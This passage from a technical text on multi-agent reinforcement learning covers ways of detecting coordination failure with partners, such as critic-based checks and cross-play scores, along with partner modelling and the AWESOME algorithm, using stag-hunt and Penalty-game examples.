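max Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, observed a₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over a₋ᵢ.

This is 4 whenever the stag hunter's partner plays B, and close to 0 when the partner picks a different but equally good reply. To calculate it, the agent must keep its critic after training and have the critic's inputs, which decentralised execution does not normally allow.

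A second check compares predicted with realised returns, and works even when the partner's actions are hidden. If the agent in the stag hunt plays repeatedly with γ = 0.9, it predicts a return of 40 and receives 0. But the agent can't tell from this gap whether the partner, the critic or bad luck is responsible. A gap also doesn't always mean that the agent should change its action, as the example of the exploring partner in the Climbing game showed. It should do so only if another action would earn more with this partner. A joint critic can help with that comparison because it already contains the value of (B, B), so the agent doesn't have to try B to learn it.

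Developers can run a third check before deployment by pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the standard procedure. For two runs k and m of a two-player game, the cross-play score is

½ [G(π₁ from k, π₂ from m) + G(π₁ from m, π₂ from k)].

The developers average this score over all pairs of different runs and subtract the result from the average score of agents paired with partners from their own run. A large gap means the agents rely on conventions that other runs do not share. In the Penalty game, if every run succeeds and the two solutions are equally likely, the expected gap is 10 − (−45) = 55.

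Too few runs can hide the problem. Two runs of the Penalty game would agree by chance 50% of the time, five runs 6% and eight runs less than 1%. Wolski and colleagues used eight runs for each version of their program because cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters.

They also asked whether agents from differently written programs would coordinate worse than agents from repeated runs of one program. They varied details such as the network's size and initial weights, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with themselves. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired within a version and 4.85 across versions, so repeated runs were a good substitute for separate programs. But they tested only Other-Play, in one game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the partners come from different learning algorithms,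 though these would not necessarily include a partner like the one that always hunts hare.

### Responding to a model of the partner

If the check fails, the agent can learn a model of its partner and play a best response to that model. A best response to a fixed partner always exists, and *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) notes that it can be deterministic when there are finitely many states and actions.

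Carroll and colleagues do this by first training a network to predict people's actions from recorded games. They then treat its predictions as part of the environment and train an agent with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. The agent no longer assumes that its partner will be as helpful as possible, but its performance depends on how well the network models its partner. In two kitchens where the model was poor, the agent's advantage over joint training was smaller. In the same study, a planner given a slightly wrong model of its partner sometimes got stuck in a loop.

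The Hanabi results also depend heavily on the model of human play. The best response in the table used a model trained on 1,858 two-player games. With a model trained on all 101,096 available games, its average score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost what the human-like bots score with each other. In three-player games, the average rose from 11.89 to 18.80.

An agent can also build its model during play and use optimism only as a starting point. Suppose it begins the stag hunt as if it had already seen its partner play A eight times and B twice. It estimates the probability of A as

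p̂ = (8 + number of As) / (10 + number of rounds),

and hunts stag while p̂ is at least 2/3. With a partner that always plays A, it hunts stag from the first round. With one that always plays B, p̂ falls to 8/13 = 0.62 after three rounds and the agent switches to hare.

But if the partner refuses 50 times and then starts to cooperate, the agent needs 97 rounds of cooperation before p̂ rises above 2/3 again. If it counted only the last ten rounds, it would need seven. However, the shorter memory makes the agent more likely to be misled by chance. A partner that plays A 80% of the time would play it fewer than seven times in about 12% of ten-round windows. The agent can partly avoid this tradeoff by keeping all its data until a test detects that the partner has changed.

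Modelling each new partner from scratch takes time, so some methods learn in advance what kinds of partner exist. Zhang and colleagues' agent gradually worked out how skilled its partner was. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, but with a weaker partner it used the other pot, where it could complete at least one soup. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested such adaptation in four-minute games of 2,400 time steps, instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly because longer games better show how teams adapt. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* points out that explicit models of teammates require a lot of computation and can struggle when the teammates are also learning.

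### Switching by a test: AWESOME

An agent can also start with an assumption about its partners and give it up when a test fails. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME* (2003), turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Each agent knows the payoffs and follows these steps:

1. It computes a Nash equilibrium and plays its part for a block of rounds.
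2. After each block, it compares how often every agent, including itself, played each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If the largest difference is small enough, it continues with the equilibrium.
3. If the test fails, it picks one of its own actions at random and plays that instead.
4. After each further block, it works out which action would have been best against the others' observed behaviour, and switches if the improvement is large enough.
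5. It also compares each agent's behaviour in successive blocks. If anyone's behaviour has changed too much, it forgets everything and returns to step 2 with the original equilibrium.

If two AWESOME agents use (A, A) as their equilibrium in the stag hunt, they will play A forever, because their behaviour matches the equilibrium exactly. If an agent's partner always plays B instead, the test fails after the first block, as long as its threshold is below 1. Unlike the conjecture, this rule therefore uses the partner's refusals to play A as evidence. The agent then picks A or B at random. If it picks B, it earns 2 and has no reason to switch again. If it picks A, it eventually sees that B would be better and switches, but its own change of action makes the next test fail, so it starts again. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so the agent needs two attempts on average.

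A correct hypothesis can fail a test by chance. Suppose a partner plays A with probability 0.5. By Chebyshev's inequality, which Conitzer and Sandholm use, the observed frequency of A over N rounds differs from 0.5 by at least ε with probability at most 1/(4Nε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 25% with 100 rounds and 1% with 2,500. If N and ε stayed fixed, a partner that randomises would eventually fail the test. The algorithm therefore lengthens the blocks as it lowers the thresholds. If the blocks grow fast enough, a correct hypothesis has a positive probability of surviving every test.

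Conitzer and Sandholm prove two results about AWESOME for any repeated game with finitely many agents and actions. If all the other agents eventually play fixed strategies, AWESOME converges to a best response with probability 1. If all the agents use AWESOME, they converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1, though not necessarily the one they computed at the start.

The guarantee covers only games with a single state and known payoffs, where agents can see each other's actions. The agents must also be able to compute an equilibrium, and all AWESOME agents must compute the same one. In the Penalty game, the algorithm therefore assumes that they all choose the same one of (A, C) and (C, A). The guarantee does not apply if a partner never stops changing its strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm also leave open how fast the algorithm converges. AWESOME may need many long blocks, and every restart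 discards what it has learned, so it is of little use to agents that meet only once. It also considers only equilibria of the single round, so it does not look for cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation.
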